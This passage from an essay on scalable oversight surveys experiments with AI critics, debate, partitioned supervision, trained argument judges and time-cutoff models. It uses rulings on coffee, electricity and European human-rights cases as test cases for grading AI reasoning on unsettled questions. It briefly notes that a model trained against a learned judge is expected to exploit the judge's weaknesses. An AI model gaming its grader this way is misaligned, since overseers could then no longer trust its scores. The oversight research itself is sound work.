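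They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages two F1 scores, one for the verdict "correct" and one for "incorrect". Each F1 score is high only if the judge is usually right when giving that verdict and gives it to most of the solutions that deserve it. A judge who calls every solution correct therefore scores badly.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from the critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
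| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

Where the critic helped, it did so mainly by reducing the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions, by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. Elasky and colleagues explain the difference between the pairings by two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's objection instead of just summarising it. Without a critic, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67–82% of the correct verdicts the team reviewed, but with one it did so in only 16–31%. Neither condition was met in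 either unsuccessful pairing, so the experiment can't show whether a critic would still help if only one were met.

The later speeches rarely changed the verdict. In 94–99% of cases in the successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit of debate by asking for one independent critique.

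The judges in these pairings also scored within 3 points of the critic, so asking the critic alone would have produced labels of about the same quality. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the developer trusts the critic. A developer can measure the critic's accuracy on programs by running the code, but there is no such test for a new ruling, so nobody can confirm that the critic is better than the scholar it is supposed to help. Elasky and colleagues leave tasks without checkable answers to future work.

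### Looking for the crux

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to resolve their disagreement instead of trying to win. Two models answered difficult exam questions, and the team kept 620 that one model got right and the other got wrong. In each of up to five turns, both models looked for the crux, the premise, inference or sub-question behind their disagreement. Each then kept its answer or adopted the other's. A weaker model read the exchange and gave the final answer.

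The judges were right 62.1% of the time after these discussions, 49.2% after ordinary debates and 57.0% after reading two independent arguments. The gain over debate is less impressive than it looks, because one of the two answers was always right and random guessing would have scored 50%. The better model of each pair had been right on 64.6% of the questions before any discussion, so a judge who always trusted that model would have done slightly better than one who read the discussions.

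The better model can also give up a correct answer during discussion. On the hardest exam, Claude Sonnet 4 was right on 63.6% of the questions on which it and GPT-4o disagreed. After the models discussed these questions, the two judges scored 38.6% and 37.5%, because the models had usually agreed on the wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. As a judge, GPT-4o mini did little to prevent it, accepting the models' agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases.

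Identifying the crux would still help a grader of rulings, because it shows which step to examine. Pushing the models to agree is harder to justify. Jiang and colleagues assume that one answer is correct and that the models are honest. If a school is divided, two models that persuade each other to agree may hide the division from the grader.

### What the grader already believes

Human judges also bring expectations about the system they are judging. In the first of two studies in *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues gave each of 192 people four questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question an AI model that they knew was usually right. When the researchers had asked the model the four questions directly, it had answered three correctly. Half the participants first read arguments the model had written for both answers.

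After talking to the model, participants were right 71% of the time, less than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its original answer. Those who had read both arguments shifted less towards the model's answer and did better when it was wrong. Overall, they were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned tests showed no significant benefit.

The second study is the one where people became more confident in wrong answers as they researched them online. Half of its 106 participants also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. They scored 73%, and the other half scored 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help. Ten more people researched the study's original questions without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, and two of them did better than all 106 participants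 in the main study. Ten people are too few to prove much, but these results show no sign that seeing the AI's answer first helped.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' experiment, in which people with an unreliable assistant outscored both the assistant alone and themselves unaided. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to be right. This suggests that many of them answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the assistant when they didn't. That strategy works only as long as people can answer some questions that the model can't, so the result is weak evidence of how well they can evaluate an argument.

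Before reading the AI system's ruling, each scholar could write down a tentative view and list the sources a good answer should discuss. The list would make omissions easier to notice. Most participants in these studies knew little about the subjects, and trained scholars may defer less to the system. But scholars who have committed to a view may reject good arguments against it, so the experimenter should compare scholars who write first with scholars who read first.

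### The Islamic rules of disputation

Muslim scholars developed detailed rules for this kind of argument, which they called *munazara*. Jurists of rival schools debated in person from the early centuries of Islam. Walter Edward Young argues in *The Dialectical Forge* (2017) that these disputes shaped the theory of Islamic law, because jurists refined their methods in response to each other's objections. Around 1300 the logician Shams al-Din al-Samarqandi wrote a short treatise with general rules for disputes in law, theology and philosophy, and later scholars wrote many commentaries on it.

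The rules assign two roles. The claimant asserts something and has to prove it. The questioner tests the proof and has nothing to prove at first. The questioner has three main moves.

| Move | What the questioner does | What a grader gets from it |
|---|---|---|
| *Man'* | Asks for proof of a particular premise | A specific step to examine, and the claimant's support for it |
| *Naqd* | Shows that the argument proves too much, because it would also establish something false | A known case to look up |
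| *Mu'arada* | Argues for the contrary conclusion | A rival argument, but no indication of which step is wrong |

A grader makes the second of these moves when they reject the rule "food is meat if it comes from an animal" by pointing to milk.

Other rules limit what the questioner may do. If a claimant only reports what an authority said, the questioner can make him show that the report is accurate, but not that the authority was right. The questioner may not ask for proof of something self-evident. Most theorists also barred him from arguing against a premise before the claimant has tried to prove it. They called this *ghasb*, or usurpation, because the questioner takes over the claimant's role. The dispute ends when the claimant can't answer an objection or the questioner has none left. This doesn't require a judge, but it shows only that the loser ran out of replies, and his position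 may still be correct.

These roles resemble the proposer and critic in Elasky and colleagues' experiment more than two debaters with opposing answers. An AI protocol could adopt several of the rules directly:

- The critic names the step it is attacking and the kind of move it is making.
- Against a citation, it may challenge only accuracy, which the grader can check by opening the book.
- When it objects that an argument proves too much, it supplies a settled case that the grader can look up.
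- It may not present its own ruling until the proposer has defended the step in question, which stops it from covering a weak objection with a long rival argument.

The protocol should let a critic argue for the contrary ruling but require the critic to label the argument clearly as such, because both arguments may be good when a school is divided. It should also limit requests for proof, because a human questioner eventually gets tired or embarrassed, while a model can generate requests for proof of every premise with very little compute. Nobody seems to have tested whether rules like these make AI critics more useful.

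The rules could not make debaters honest. Al-Ghazali wrote that a debater should be like someone looking for a lost animal, who doesn't mind whether he or a helper finds it. He complained that scholars of his day debated for victory and reputation. Training an AI system to win debates rewards the behaviour he complained about.

### A debate that ends in a choice of principle

A question about paper money shows how such a debate might go. Shafi'i jurists explained the ban on unequal exchanges of gold and silver by the metals' use as money. When banknotes replaced gold and silver, jurists had to decide whether the ban covered banknotes too. A Shafi'i derivation might forbid exchanging 100 notes for 110 of the same currency, on the ground that the ban covers whatever serves as money. One AI system would defend this step and another would question it.

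The questioner first asks for proof that serving as money is the rationale. The defender cites several Shafi'i works, which the grader can check. The questioner then objects that the argument proves too much. Copper coins also served as money, yet al-Nawawi allowed people to exchange them in unequal amounts even where they circulated like gold and silver. The grader can look up this passage too, and it shows the step is wrong as written.

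The defender now argues more narrowly that the school limited the rationale to gold and silver when these were the principal money, that banknotes have since taken over that role, and that a ban excluding them would hardly affect modern trade. The questioner replies that a scholar can't extend a rationale the school limited to two metals just because the limit has become inconvenient.

Neither side has a passage that decides between these positions. The two sides disagree about whether a later scholar should keep to the school's stated rationale or preserve its purpose when circumstances change, and a trained Shafi'i could defend either view. The grader has learned that the citations are accurate, that the original step overstated the rationale and that the ruling now depends on the choice between these two principles. But the grader still does not know which ruling is right.

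If the protocol requires a winner, the grader's preference for one principle decides the result, and training teaches the model that preference as if it were better reasoning. The experimenter should therefore allow a third verdict, that the derivation holds if one accepts a named principle. A model that is losing an argument about a fact might claim that the dispute is about principle. To prevent this, the experimenter can require the model to name a recognised authority of the school on each side.

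In 1986 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy decided that paper money is subject to the same rules as gold and silver. Its decision guides many Muslims in practice, but it does not show that the questioner in this debate argued badly.

### One specialist for each step

An experimenter can divide the derivation among several graders instead of giving one grader a critic. Each grader checks only the part they are trained to judge. A specialist in the reports about the Prophet checks the quotations, a legal theorist checks the rationale and an economist checks the claims about money.

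The evidence for this method is discouraging. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes 2020 experiments by William Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their opinions of single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

Small errors also add up. If twelve specialists each wrongly reject a sound step 3% of the time, and one rejection is enough to reject the derivation, together they reject 31% of sound derivations.

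A derivation can also fail in a way that no single specialist sees. In the paper-money case, an economist might approve the step "banknotes are money", meaning that people accept them in payment. A Shafi'i scholar might approve the step "people may exchange money only in equal amounts", taking money to mean gold and silver. Each step is right as its specialist understands it, but the conclusion doesn't follow because "money" means something different in each. One scholar of the school should therefore read the whole derivation after the specialists have finished.

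### Experts who can only rule answers out

Sometimes no expert knows the answer to a question, but each can rule out some possible answers. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient does not have heart disease without knowing what the patient does have. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from judgements like this.

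Each question has $K$ options, one of which is correct, and each option has its own specialist. The experimenter picks a specialist at random and asks whether that specialist's option is the answer. If the specialist says yes, the experimenter has an ordinary answer key for the question. If the specialist says no, the experimenter knows one wrong option, and every wrong option was equally likely to be the one ruled out.

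Let $A$ be the model's accuracy and $r$ the rate at which it picks the option that a specialist has ruled out. When the model is right, it never picks that option. When it is wrong, which happens with probability $1-A$, it has picked one of the $K-1$ wrong options, and the chance that the specialist named the same one is $1/(K-1)$. Therefore

$$r = \frac{1-A}{K-1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad A = 1-(K-1)r$$

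If a model answers 300 questions with four options each and picks the excluded option 30 times, $r$ is 0.1 and its estimated accuracy is 70%. Nobody needs to know the correct answers to make this estimate, but it is imprecise because each judgement carries little information. Its standard error here is about 5 percentage points, twice what 300 ordinary answers would give. To match their precision, the experimenter needs $1+(K-2)/A$ times as many judgements, almost four times as many here.

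Yin and colleagues tested the formula on datasets with known answers and generated the specialists' judgements from those answers instead of asking specialists. On medical exam questions, 300 judgements gave an average estimate of 92.7%, the same as the model's score on the full dataset. On a small set of financial reports from 16 industries, the estimate was 10.8%, with a standard deviation of 16 points, compared with 19.4% from ordinary answers. The team also used such judgements to guide an automatic search for better arrangements of AI agents. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks, but for each benchmark the team ran the search with both the formula and the uncorrected rate and reported the better result.

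The method doesn't help when the only options are "permitted" and "forbidden", since ruling out one establishes the other. It could apply to the five grades into which Islamic jurists commonly sort acts: obligatory, recommended, permitted, disliked and forbidden. The experimenter would have to choose at random which grade to ask the scholar to rule out, because scholars who could choose would often exclude an absurd option, such as that eating a new food is obligatory. The model would never pick that option, so its estimated accuracy would be 100%. Discarding every case in which the scholar answers "I don't know" causes the same problem, because the remaining cases are mostly easy exclusions.

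Even a few mistakes by the specialists can noticeably lower the estimated accuracy. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% on questions with four options, and 5% of the options that specialists rule out are correct. Then $r = 0.95 \times 0.2/3 + 0.05 \times 0.8 \approx 0.103$, and the formula gives an estimated accuracy of 69%.

A more serious difficulty arises when a question has several admissible rulings. If $M$ of the $K$ options are admissible and specialists rule out only inadmissible ones, a model that gives an admissible answer with probability $A$ picks the excluded option at the rate

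$$r = \frac{1-A}{K-M}$$

With four options, two of them admissible, a model that is right 80% of the time has $r = 0.1$, and the original formula gives 70%. A model that is right 20% of the time has $r = 0.4$, and the formula gives −20%. Replacing $K-1$ with $K-M$ would correct both results, but on an unsettled question scholars may disagree about $M$, and $M$ may differ from question to question.

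In the extreme case, every option is the ruling of some school, as in the 800 IslamicMMLU questions that name no school. $K-M$ is then zero, so there is no option to rule out. If the experimenter asked a specialist from each school about that school's ruling, every specialist would say yes. If each specialist instead rejected everything except their own school's ruling, the formula would measure agreement with whichever schools the experimenter asked. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a new measure of accuracy when the boundary of the correct answer is ambiguous.

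### Accepting a claim only after enough passed checks

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc suggest a rule for deciding when a person has checked an AI system's claim thoroughly enough. The person questions the system and runs a series of small checks. If a check fails, the person stops and rejects the claim. Each passed check adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold fixed in advance. If they run out of time first, they also reject the claim.

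For each check, the person needs an upper limit $q$ on the chance that a false claim would pass it, whatever the AI system says. People make mistakes too, so let $c$ be the chance that the person carries out the check correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

$$\bar q = 1-c(1-q)$$

The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by $1/\bar q$. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim below 5%, the person accepts when the evidence reaches 20. If $q = 0.5$ and $c = 0.98$, $\bar q$ is 0.51 and five passed checks are enough, since $0.51^5 \approx 0.035$. But a true claim must also pass all five. If the AI system answers adequately 99% of the time and the person checks correctly 98% of the time, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim is $(0.99 \times 0.98)^5$, or about 86%. The 5% limit applies to each false claim, so it does not mean that 95% of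 accepted claims are true. If most of the claims checked are false, many of the accepted ones may be false.

Several small checks can be safer than one large check, because a tired reviewer may get the large one wrong. In a matrix multiplication example, Zhang and colleagues compare five quick random tests with doing the whole multiplication by hand. The false acceptance rate is at most 3.3% for the quick tests and 6.2% for the full calculation, so only the quick tests are sure to meet the 5% target. These figures depend on how difficult each task is assumed to be for a person, and the full calculation would also meet the target if it were half as demanding as they assume. No people took part in their simulations. A second AI model did the checking, and the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

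Their main example is a conference schedule. The organiser lists every requirement, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once, and repeatedly draws one at random to check. A grader could check the citations in a ruling the same way. If a quarter of 40 citations are false, 11 random checks reduce the chance of missing them all to below 5%. If only one is false, the grader needs 119 draws for the same assurance, because draws can repeat, so it is much better to check all 40 once. Random checks are therefore likely to catch a model that invents many sources but can easily miss a single false citation.

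The rule covers much less of a derivation than this example suggests. "Every quotation is accurate" has a complete list of checks. "No important source is missing" is also true or false, but nobody has the full list to draw checks from, so the grader can't know the chance that a false claim would pass. The method doesn't cover whether a scholar should keep a school's stated rationale or preserve its purpose, since Zhang and colleagues exclude statements without a definite truth value. An experimenter could still use the rule as a first filter and send scholars only the derivations whose citations have passed.

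## Training on settled questions and testing on later rulings

Debate, critique and divided checking all help a grader reach a better verdict on an unsettled question. A developer could also try to do without that verdict by training a model only on questions the school has settled and hoping it reasons equally well on the rest.

Bowkis and colleagues call the checkable task a "training proxy" and the task the developer cares about the "true task". They point out that nobody can directly measure how well skill carries over from one to the other, because that would take a reliable way to evaluate the true task. They think models learned to write well from feedback on similar tasks, since people can judge writing fairly reliably, rather than by carrying over skill from checkable training. If so, their good writing gives little reason to expect good work on tasks where human feedback misleads.

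### Weak supervisors and easy questions

In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied a version of this problem that they called weak-to-strong generalisation. They trained a strong model on answers from a much weaker one, which stood in for human supervisors who know less than the system they supervise. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

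$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model taught by the weak one} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model taught the right answers} - \text{weak model}}$$

If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong one scores 80% when trained on the right answers and 75% when trained on the weak model's answers, the strong model has recovered 15 of the 20 points in the gap, a share of 0.75. The strong models usually outperformed the weak models that trained them, but they recovered much less of the gap when predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer, which is the task most like grading a ruling.

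Other researchers asked whether training on easy questions helps with hard ones. In 2024 Peter Hase and colleagues reported that it helped almost as much as training on the hard questions themselves. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much less transfer. They suspected that earlier studies had relied too heavily on people's ideas of what is difficult, so they estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of models on six benchmarks. In their formula, a model with ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $\beta$ correctly with probability

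$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty answers correctly half the time, and one whose ability is two points higher answers correctly 88% of the time. Kordi and colleagues sorted each benchmark into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped mostly on neighbouring levels and sometimes made models worse on distant ones. Human measures of difficulty were also a poor guide to what was difficult for models. The number of reasoning steps a problem needs correlated with its difficulty for models at 0.49 on one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 on another. Scholars may therefore be unable to tell which settled questions will be easy for a model.

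Kordi and colleagues trained models only to imitate correct answers, and the training method seems to matter. *MetaLint* (2025) trained small models on coding rules whose violations are easy to detect and tested them on hard rules selected by hand. Imitation mainly taught the models the right format, and further training on better and worse answers improved their detection of violations. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that every method except plain imitation carried over from easy planning problems to harder ones, and reinforcement learning did best. But when the same procedure appeared in a different form, transfer was close to zero or negative, and improving it required a two-stage training curriculum.

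Settled and unsettled questions can differ in the kind of argument they require as well as in difficulty. A question about exchanging a new metal resembles the settled question about iron, and a model could answer it by applying the same rationale. A question that depends on public interest requires a different kind of argument. These experiments give some reason to expect transfer in the first case and little reason to expect it in the second. None of them required a model to derive a legal ruling, and all of them had right answers to test against.

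### A judge trained on philosophical arguments

A developer can also train directly on questions without an answer key, if experts can judge the arguments. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected 951 critiques of positions in ethics, decision theory, AI safety and other fields. Raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on features such as how central its target was to the position, how strongly it attacked that target and whether its claims were correct. They then gave it an overall score.

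The premise is that people can agree about arguments more easily than about conclusions, and insider grading depends on it too. Four raters independently marked the same 52 critiques, and two others marked some of them. The raters then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their differences, after which all but three of the large disagreements had shrunk to 0.3 or less. In one case, raters closely agreed on a critique's strength although they disagreed about whether its conclusion was right. These results are encouraging, but the raters were collaborators on one project, so they are limited evidence of how well scholars of a religious school would agree.

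Cooper and colleagues found that letting a model reason before rating a critique made little difference. They guessed that developers train reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that the skill does not carry over to rating critiques. That result may be out of date. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a 2026 post, reports a small test in which Claude Opus 4.8 rated critiques better after reasoning, and its error fell from 0.065 to 0.050.

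The post describes training Qwen 3.6-27B, a model that anyone can download, to judge critiques using the experts' ratings. The judge gives each critique a digit from 0 to 9 without writing out any reasoning. Its error is the share of pairs of critiques that it ranks in the wrong order, with each mistake weighted by how far apart the expert rated them. The researchers repeated the experiment on five splits of the data, one with 343 training critiques. Training improved the judge every time and closed about half of its gap to Opus 4.8. In a follow-up on one split, longer training reduced the error from 0.111 to 0.053.

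Most of the gain came from rejecting bad critiques. One test set contained 58 model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. Before training, the judge gave 29% of them a score of 0.9 or more; after training, it gave none of them a score that high. It also stopped overrating bad critiques written by people, which it had done less often. The improvement persisted when the researchers had the critiques reworded, which suggests that the judge had not simply learned to distrust the style of AI writing. The improvement was less consistent on Mandarin translations, though longer training seemed to help there too.

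A few hundred marked derivations might similarly produce a useful first filter for rulings. But rejecting fluent nonsense is easier than choosing between Weiss's and Schachter's accounts of cultivated beef. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the dataset, so a judge trained on them may largely learn Cooper's standards. The researchers have not yet trained a model to score well with the judge, and they expect such a model to find ways to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

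### Can AI do philosophy?

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds at perhaps 60% that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. The post points out that people already know things nobody can check, such as that stars continue to exist after they pass beyond the visible universe. Evolution selected people for reproduction, but the general intelligence it produced also made them capable of philosophy. Training on checkable tasks might similarly give AI the general intelligence to do philosophy.

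A reader on Forethought's site objects that confidence about distant stars comes from physics, which observation has tested thoroughly. On this view, the example shows only that people can draw conclusions about things they cannot check when a well-tested theory connects those things to ones they can check.

Bentham's Bulldog discusses a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman for choosing good methods of reasoning by testing them. Developers would build several highly capable AI systems, each with different rules for forming beliefs. One might give more weight to intuitions and another to simple theories. The developers would see which did best at mathematics, science and forecasting, and then ask it the questions whose answers nobody can check.

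Bentham's Bulldog concedes that good reasoning in domains where answers can be checked may differ from good reasoning elsewhere. In science it may mostly mean preferring simple theories that fit the data, while in ethics it may depend on starting with the right intuitions. Bentham's Bulldog replies that if this plan fails, it is hard to see what else could assure people that an AI system's answers are right. A reader finds this reply too hasty, since developers could also ask whether the system's basic norms are plausible in themselves and adjust for known differences between the domains.

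The dispute over cultivated beef in religious law illustrates the objection. One account holds that meat must have grown as part of an animal, and the other holds that it need not have. The two accounts agree on every settled case, so a contest on settled questions can't be used to choose between systems that follow them. The contest would eliminate systems that fail on known cases, but it might leave several that pass and still disagree on unsettled ones.

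Bentham's Bulldog also describes a process in which philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning rather than on whether they agree with the conclusions, and the resulting systems grade the next generation. This works only if graders can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Rabbi Meir's colleagues couldn't follow his reasoning to its end, which suggests that graders may eventually lose this ability.

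### Questions that the school later answered

Bowkis and colleagues' objection does not rule out measuring transfer on old questions, because the answers eventually arrived. The researchers suggest testing training proxies on finished research that postdates a model's data, using weaker models with earlier cut-offs if necessary. A model could be tested in the same way on rulings issued after its cut-off.

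The experimenter chooses a date when a question was open and assembles the sources and facts a scholar could have known then. A model trained on the school's settled law, with everything after that date withheld, writes a derivation and estimates how likely the school is to accept each possible ruling. Insider graders mark the derivation before the experimenter compares its ruling and reasons with those the school came to accept.

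This would also test the graders. If the school later accepted 80% of the rulings whose derivations the graders approved and 40% of those they rejected, their approval would help predict acceptance. If the figures were 62% and 60%, it would barely help. The experimenter should also compare the model with a simple rule such as "always forbid", which may do well if the school usually forbids new things.

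### Coffee in the sixteenth century

Coffee reached Mecca from Yemen, where Sufis drank it to stay awake for their devotions. The historian Ralph Hattox describes the dispute that followed in *Coffee and Coffeehouses* (1985). In 1511 Kha'ir Beg, the official who supervised Mecca's markets, called an assembly of jurists after seeing people drink coffee at night near the mosque. The jurists condemned the gatherings. On the drink itself, they began from the principle that plants are permitted unless they prove harmful, and turned to medical evidence. Two physicians testified that coffee was harmful, and some witnesses said it had affected their minds. The assembly declared it forbidden, and officials burned supplies of it. But the sultan's decree from Cairo banned disorderly gatherings, not the drink.

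Opponents compared coffee to wine. Since intoxication was the accepted reason for the ban on wine, the legal question was whether coffee intoxicates. Defenders answered that it sharpens the mind instead of clouding it. Other opponents relied on the medical theory of the time, or objected that coffee drinkers passed round a cup like wine drinkers and kept bad company. In the 1530s, after a preacher's attacks had led to violence against coffeehouses in Cairo, the Hanafi judge Ibn Ilyas served coffee to a group and talked with them for hours to observe its effects. He found no intoxication and permitted it. Later Ottoman jurists argued about whether roasting turned the beans into charcoal, which people may not eat. By the 1590s the empire's chief jurist, Bostanzade Mehmed, had ruled in favour of coffee, and permission became the normal view.

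With a cut-off of 1510, a good derivation would treat intoxication as the decisive point, make the answer depend on coffee's effects, and include a way to find out what they are. A model could produce all this and still give the wrong ruling if its file contained only the physicians' evidence. The experimenter should therefore give it both sides' factual claims or ask for a conditional ruling. The file may also lack the best arguments of coffee's opponents, because a major source for the events of 1511 is a treatise that al-Jaziri wrote in the 1550s to defend coffee.

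### Electricity on the Sabbath

Electricity is a harder case because scholars disagreed about the rationale. Suppose the experimenter sets the cut-off at 1890 and asks about a device in which nothing glows, such as an electric bell. In the 1890s Yitzchak Schmelkes, a rabbi in Lemberg (now Lviv), argued that completing a circuit creates something new. He compared it to adding fragrance to a garment, which the Talmud forbids on the Sabbath. Auerbach, who published a book on electricity in 1935, answered that later scholars may not extend that ban beyond the cases the Talmud names. Karelitz's argument from building came after that. Orthodox practice came to forbid using such devices, but without an agreed reason.

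A ruling by respected scholars could also lose support later. On festivals, Jewish law permits taking a flame from an existing fire but not making a new one. Yechiel Michel Epstein, a leading authority around 1900, allowed people to switch on electric lights on those days because he reasoned that the fire was already present in the current. Most later authorities rejected this. An experimenter who checked the same derivation against the school's answer in 1905 and again in 1955 could mark it right the first time and wrong the second.

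| | Coffee | A device with no glowing part |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 1510 | 1890 |
| What was open | Whether coffee has a known rationale, intoxication | Which rationale, if any, covers closing a circuit |
| What became accepted | Permission | Prohibition in Orthodox practice, for disputed reasons |
| What the outcome can score | The ruling and its main reason | Mostly the ruling |

A model might argue that no existing ban applies to the electric bell. The experimenter would have to mark that ruling as a failure, although Auerbach himself found the arguments for a ban weak.

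### What spoils the test

A school may settle a question for reasons that have little to do with the derivation. Coffee was popular and profitable for merchants, which probably made a ban hard to maintain. Rulers also had political reasons to dislike places where people gathered to talk, and Sultan Murad IV closed Istanbul's coffeehouses in 1633, long after jurists had generally accepted the drink. A model that predicts such outcomes well may have learned about power and custom instead of law. Marking the reasons separately helps, but jurists who give way to custom often write a legal argument for doing so.

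Different communities sometimes keep different rulings on the same question. In 1950 the law committee of Conservative Judaism accepted a responsum that allowed people to use electric lights on the Sabbath, while Orthodox authorities continued to forbid it. Before running the test, the experimenter has to name the community whose later practice will count. Otherwise, the experimenter could defend almost any ruling by pointing to some community that accepted it.

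A test on settled cases also leaves out the questions that never settled, which are probably the hardest. Suppose a school faced 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and has since settled 90 of the easy ones and 30 of the hard ones. A model that gives sound rulings on 90% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones would score 82.5% on the settled cases, but would give sound rulings on only about 64% of the 80 questions still open. The experimenter can reduce this bias by drawing questions from a collection compiled at the cut-off date, without checking whether they were later settled, and reporting how many never were.

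Later knowledge is the hardest problem to remove. Any current model knows that Muslims drink coffee, and telling it to act as if the year were 1510 doesn't solve this. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when its connection to the question is indirect. The graders also know the outcome, so they may find a derivation that permits coffee more convincing. Obscure questions from collections such as al-Wansharisi's would help with both problems, though the experimenter may struggle to find out what the school eventually decided.

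### Models that stop at a date

Some researchers train language models only on text from before a chosen date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mostly English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents a Polish model trained on text from before 1918 and lists other such models, including the ChronoGPT family, which has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024.

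They are not yet strong enough to write a derivation worth grading. Luo and colleagues compared several of them on the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions on which guessing scores about 25%. TypewriterLM scored 27.9%, talkie 35.6%, and Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, 51.6%. Levine and colleagues found that removing questions about things unknown in 1930 only halved the gap on such tests between talkie and a modern model of the same design. When given examples of computer programs, talkie could write only one-line programs or small variations on the examples. On *Chronologic*, a 2026 benchmark about representing the past, the conversational version of talkie scored 22.6 for knowledge and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2, although talkie kept closer to the language of the period.

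These models also contain some later facts. Talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Its makers also used current Claude models to teach it conversation, which they say inevitably shaped its behaviour. A further problem for rulings is that talkie and TypewriterLM were trained on English books, while the relevant law is in Arabic and Hebrew. A model of Arabic law before 1511 would have far less text to learn from. Researchers could put the main sources in its prompt, but the model would still need to reason about them well.

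An experimenter who wants to use capable models today will have to choose recent questions and wait for the answers. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's resolution on cultivated meat, from May 2025, would suit a model whose training data ended before then, although that data might include Singapore's fatwa on the subject, published more than a year earlier. Few schools settle a question while a model is still current.

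### The European Court of Human Rights

A court that regularly publishes reasoned judgments makes this easier. For *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) collected 30 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights on freedom of expression. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts of each case and asked whether the state had violated the applicant's rights. The court's test has four steps: whether the state interfered with expression, whether it had a legal basis, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether the interference was necessary in a democratic society. Three senior law students compared the model's treatment of each step with the court's, scoring it from 1 to 5, or 0 if the model omitted the step.

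The court published the judgments from April 2025 onwards, but GPT-5.4's training data run to the end of August 2025. Raina and colleagues acknowledge that roughly half the cases could fall within that overlap. They expect little memorisation because the cases were new and not widely discussed, but they did not rule it out. They also gave the model the list of precedents the court had cited, which a scholar facing an open question would have to find. They took the facts from the finished judgments, so the court had already selected the ones that mattered.

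Even with this help, the model predicted poorly. Of the 22 cases the students assessed, 77% ended in a violation. Under two of the three prompts, the model was exactly as accurate as always answering "violation", and under the third it got one more case right. A prompt with an expert's description of the four steps raised the average score for the steps from 3.95 to 4.45 but did not make the predictions more accurate.

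The model did worst on the steps that required judgement. In a Turkish case about material sent to a prisoner, the court distinguished photocopies from published books, because staff could not reasonably check large numbers of copies for hidden messages. The model missed this practical point. It also reached no firm conclusion, writing only that the facts "strongly" supported a finding of unlawfulness. The comparison was partly unfair, because the court knew from the parties' submissions that they agreed about the legal basis, and the model was not given those submissions.

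Raina and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.08 between the quality of the reasoning and the accuracy of the prediction, and concluded that accuracy is a poor stand-in for good reasoning. The caution is sensible, but the result is too weak to show that the two are unrelated. It rests on 60 assessments of the same 22 cases, and even 60 independent assessments would be compatible with a correlation anywhere from about −0.18 to 0.33. Nearly all the scores were also high, and so little variation makes a relationship harder to detect. The students' scores were usually within a point of each other, but after correction for chance their agreement on the quality of the steps was only 0.09. Scores that unreliable would hide much of any real relationship.

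Three AI judges agreed with each other much more, at 0.41, but their scores correlated with the students' average at only 0.16 to 0.33. The AI judges may share habits that the students don't, so their consistency doesn't justify replacing human graders with them.

The students graded with the court's reasoning beside them, so their scores measure how closely the model followed the court. A sound argument that the court had not considered could have lost marks. In a test on rulings, graders could mark each derivation before and after seeing the school's reasoning, which would show how much their judgement depends on knowing the answer.

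## Where the comparison with AI oversight breaks down

Testing against later rulings means counting a ruling as correct if a school accepts it. This is true in parts of religious law, where acceptance makes a ruling correct, but an AI system does not become safe because its reviewers accept it.

### When acceptance makes a ruling correct

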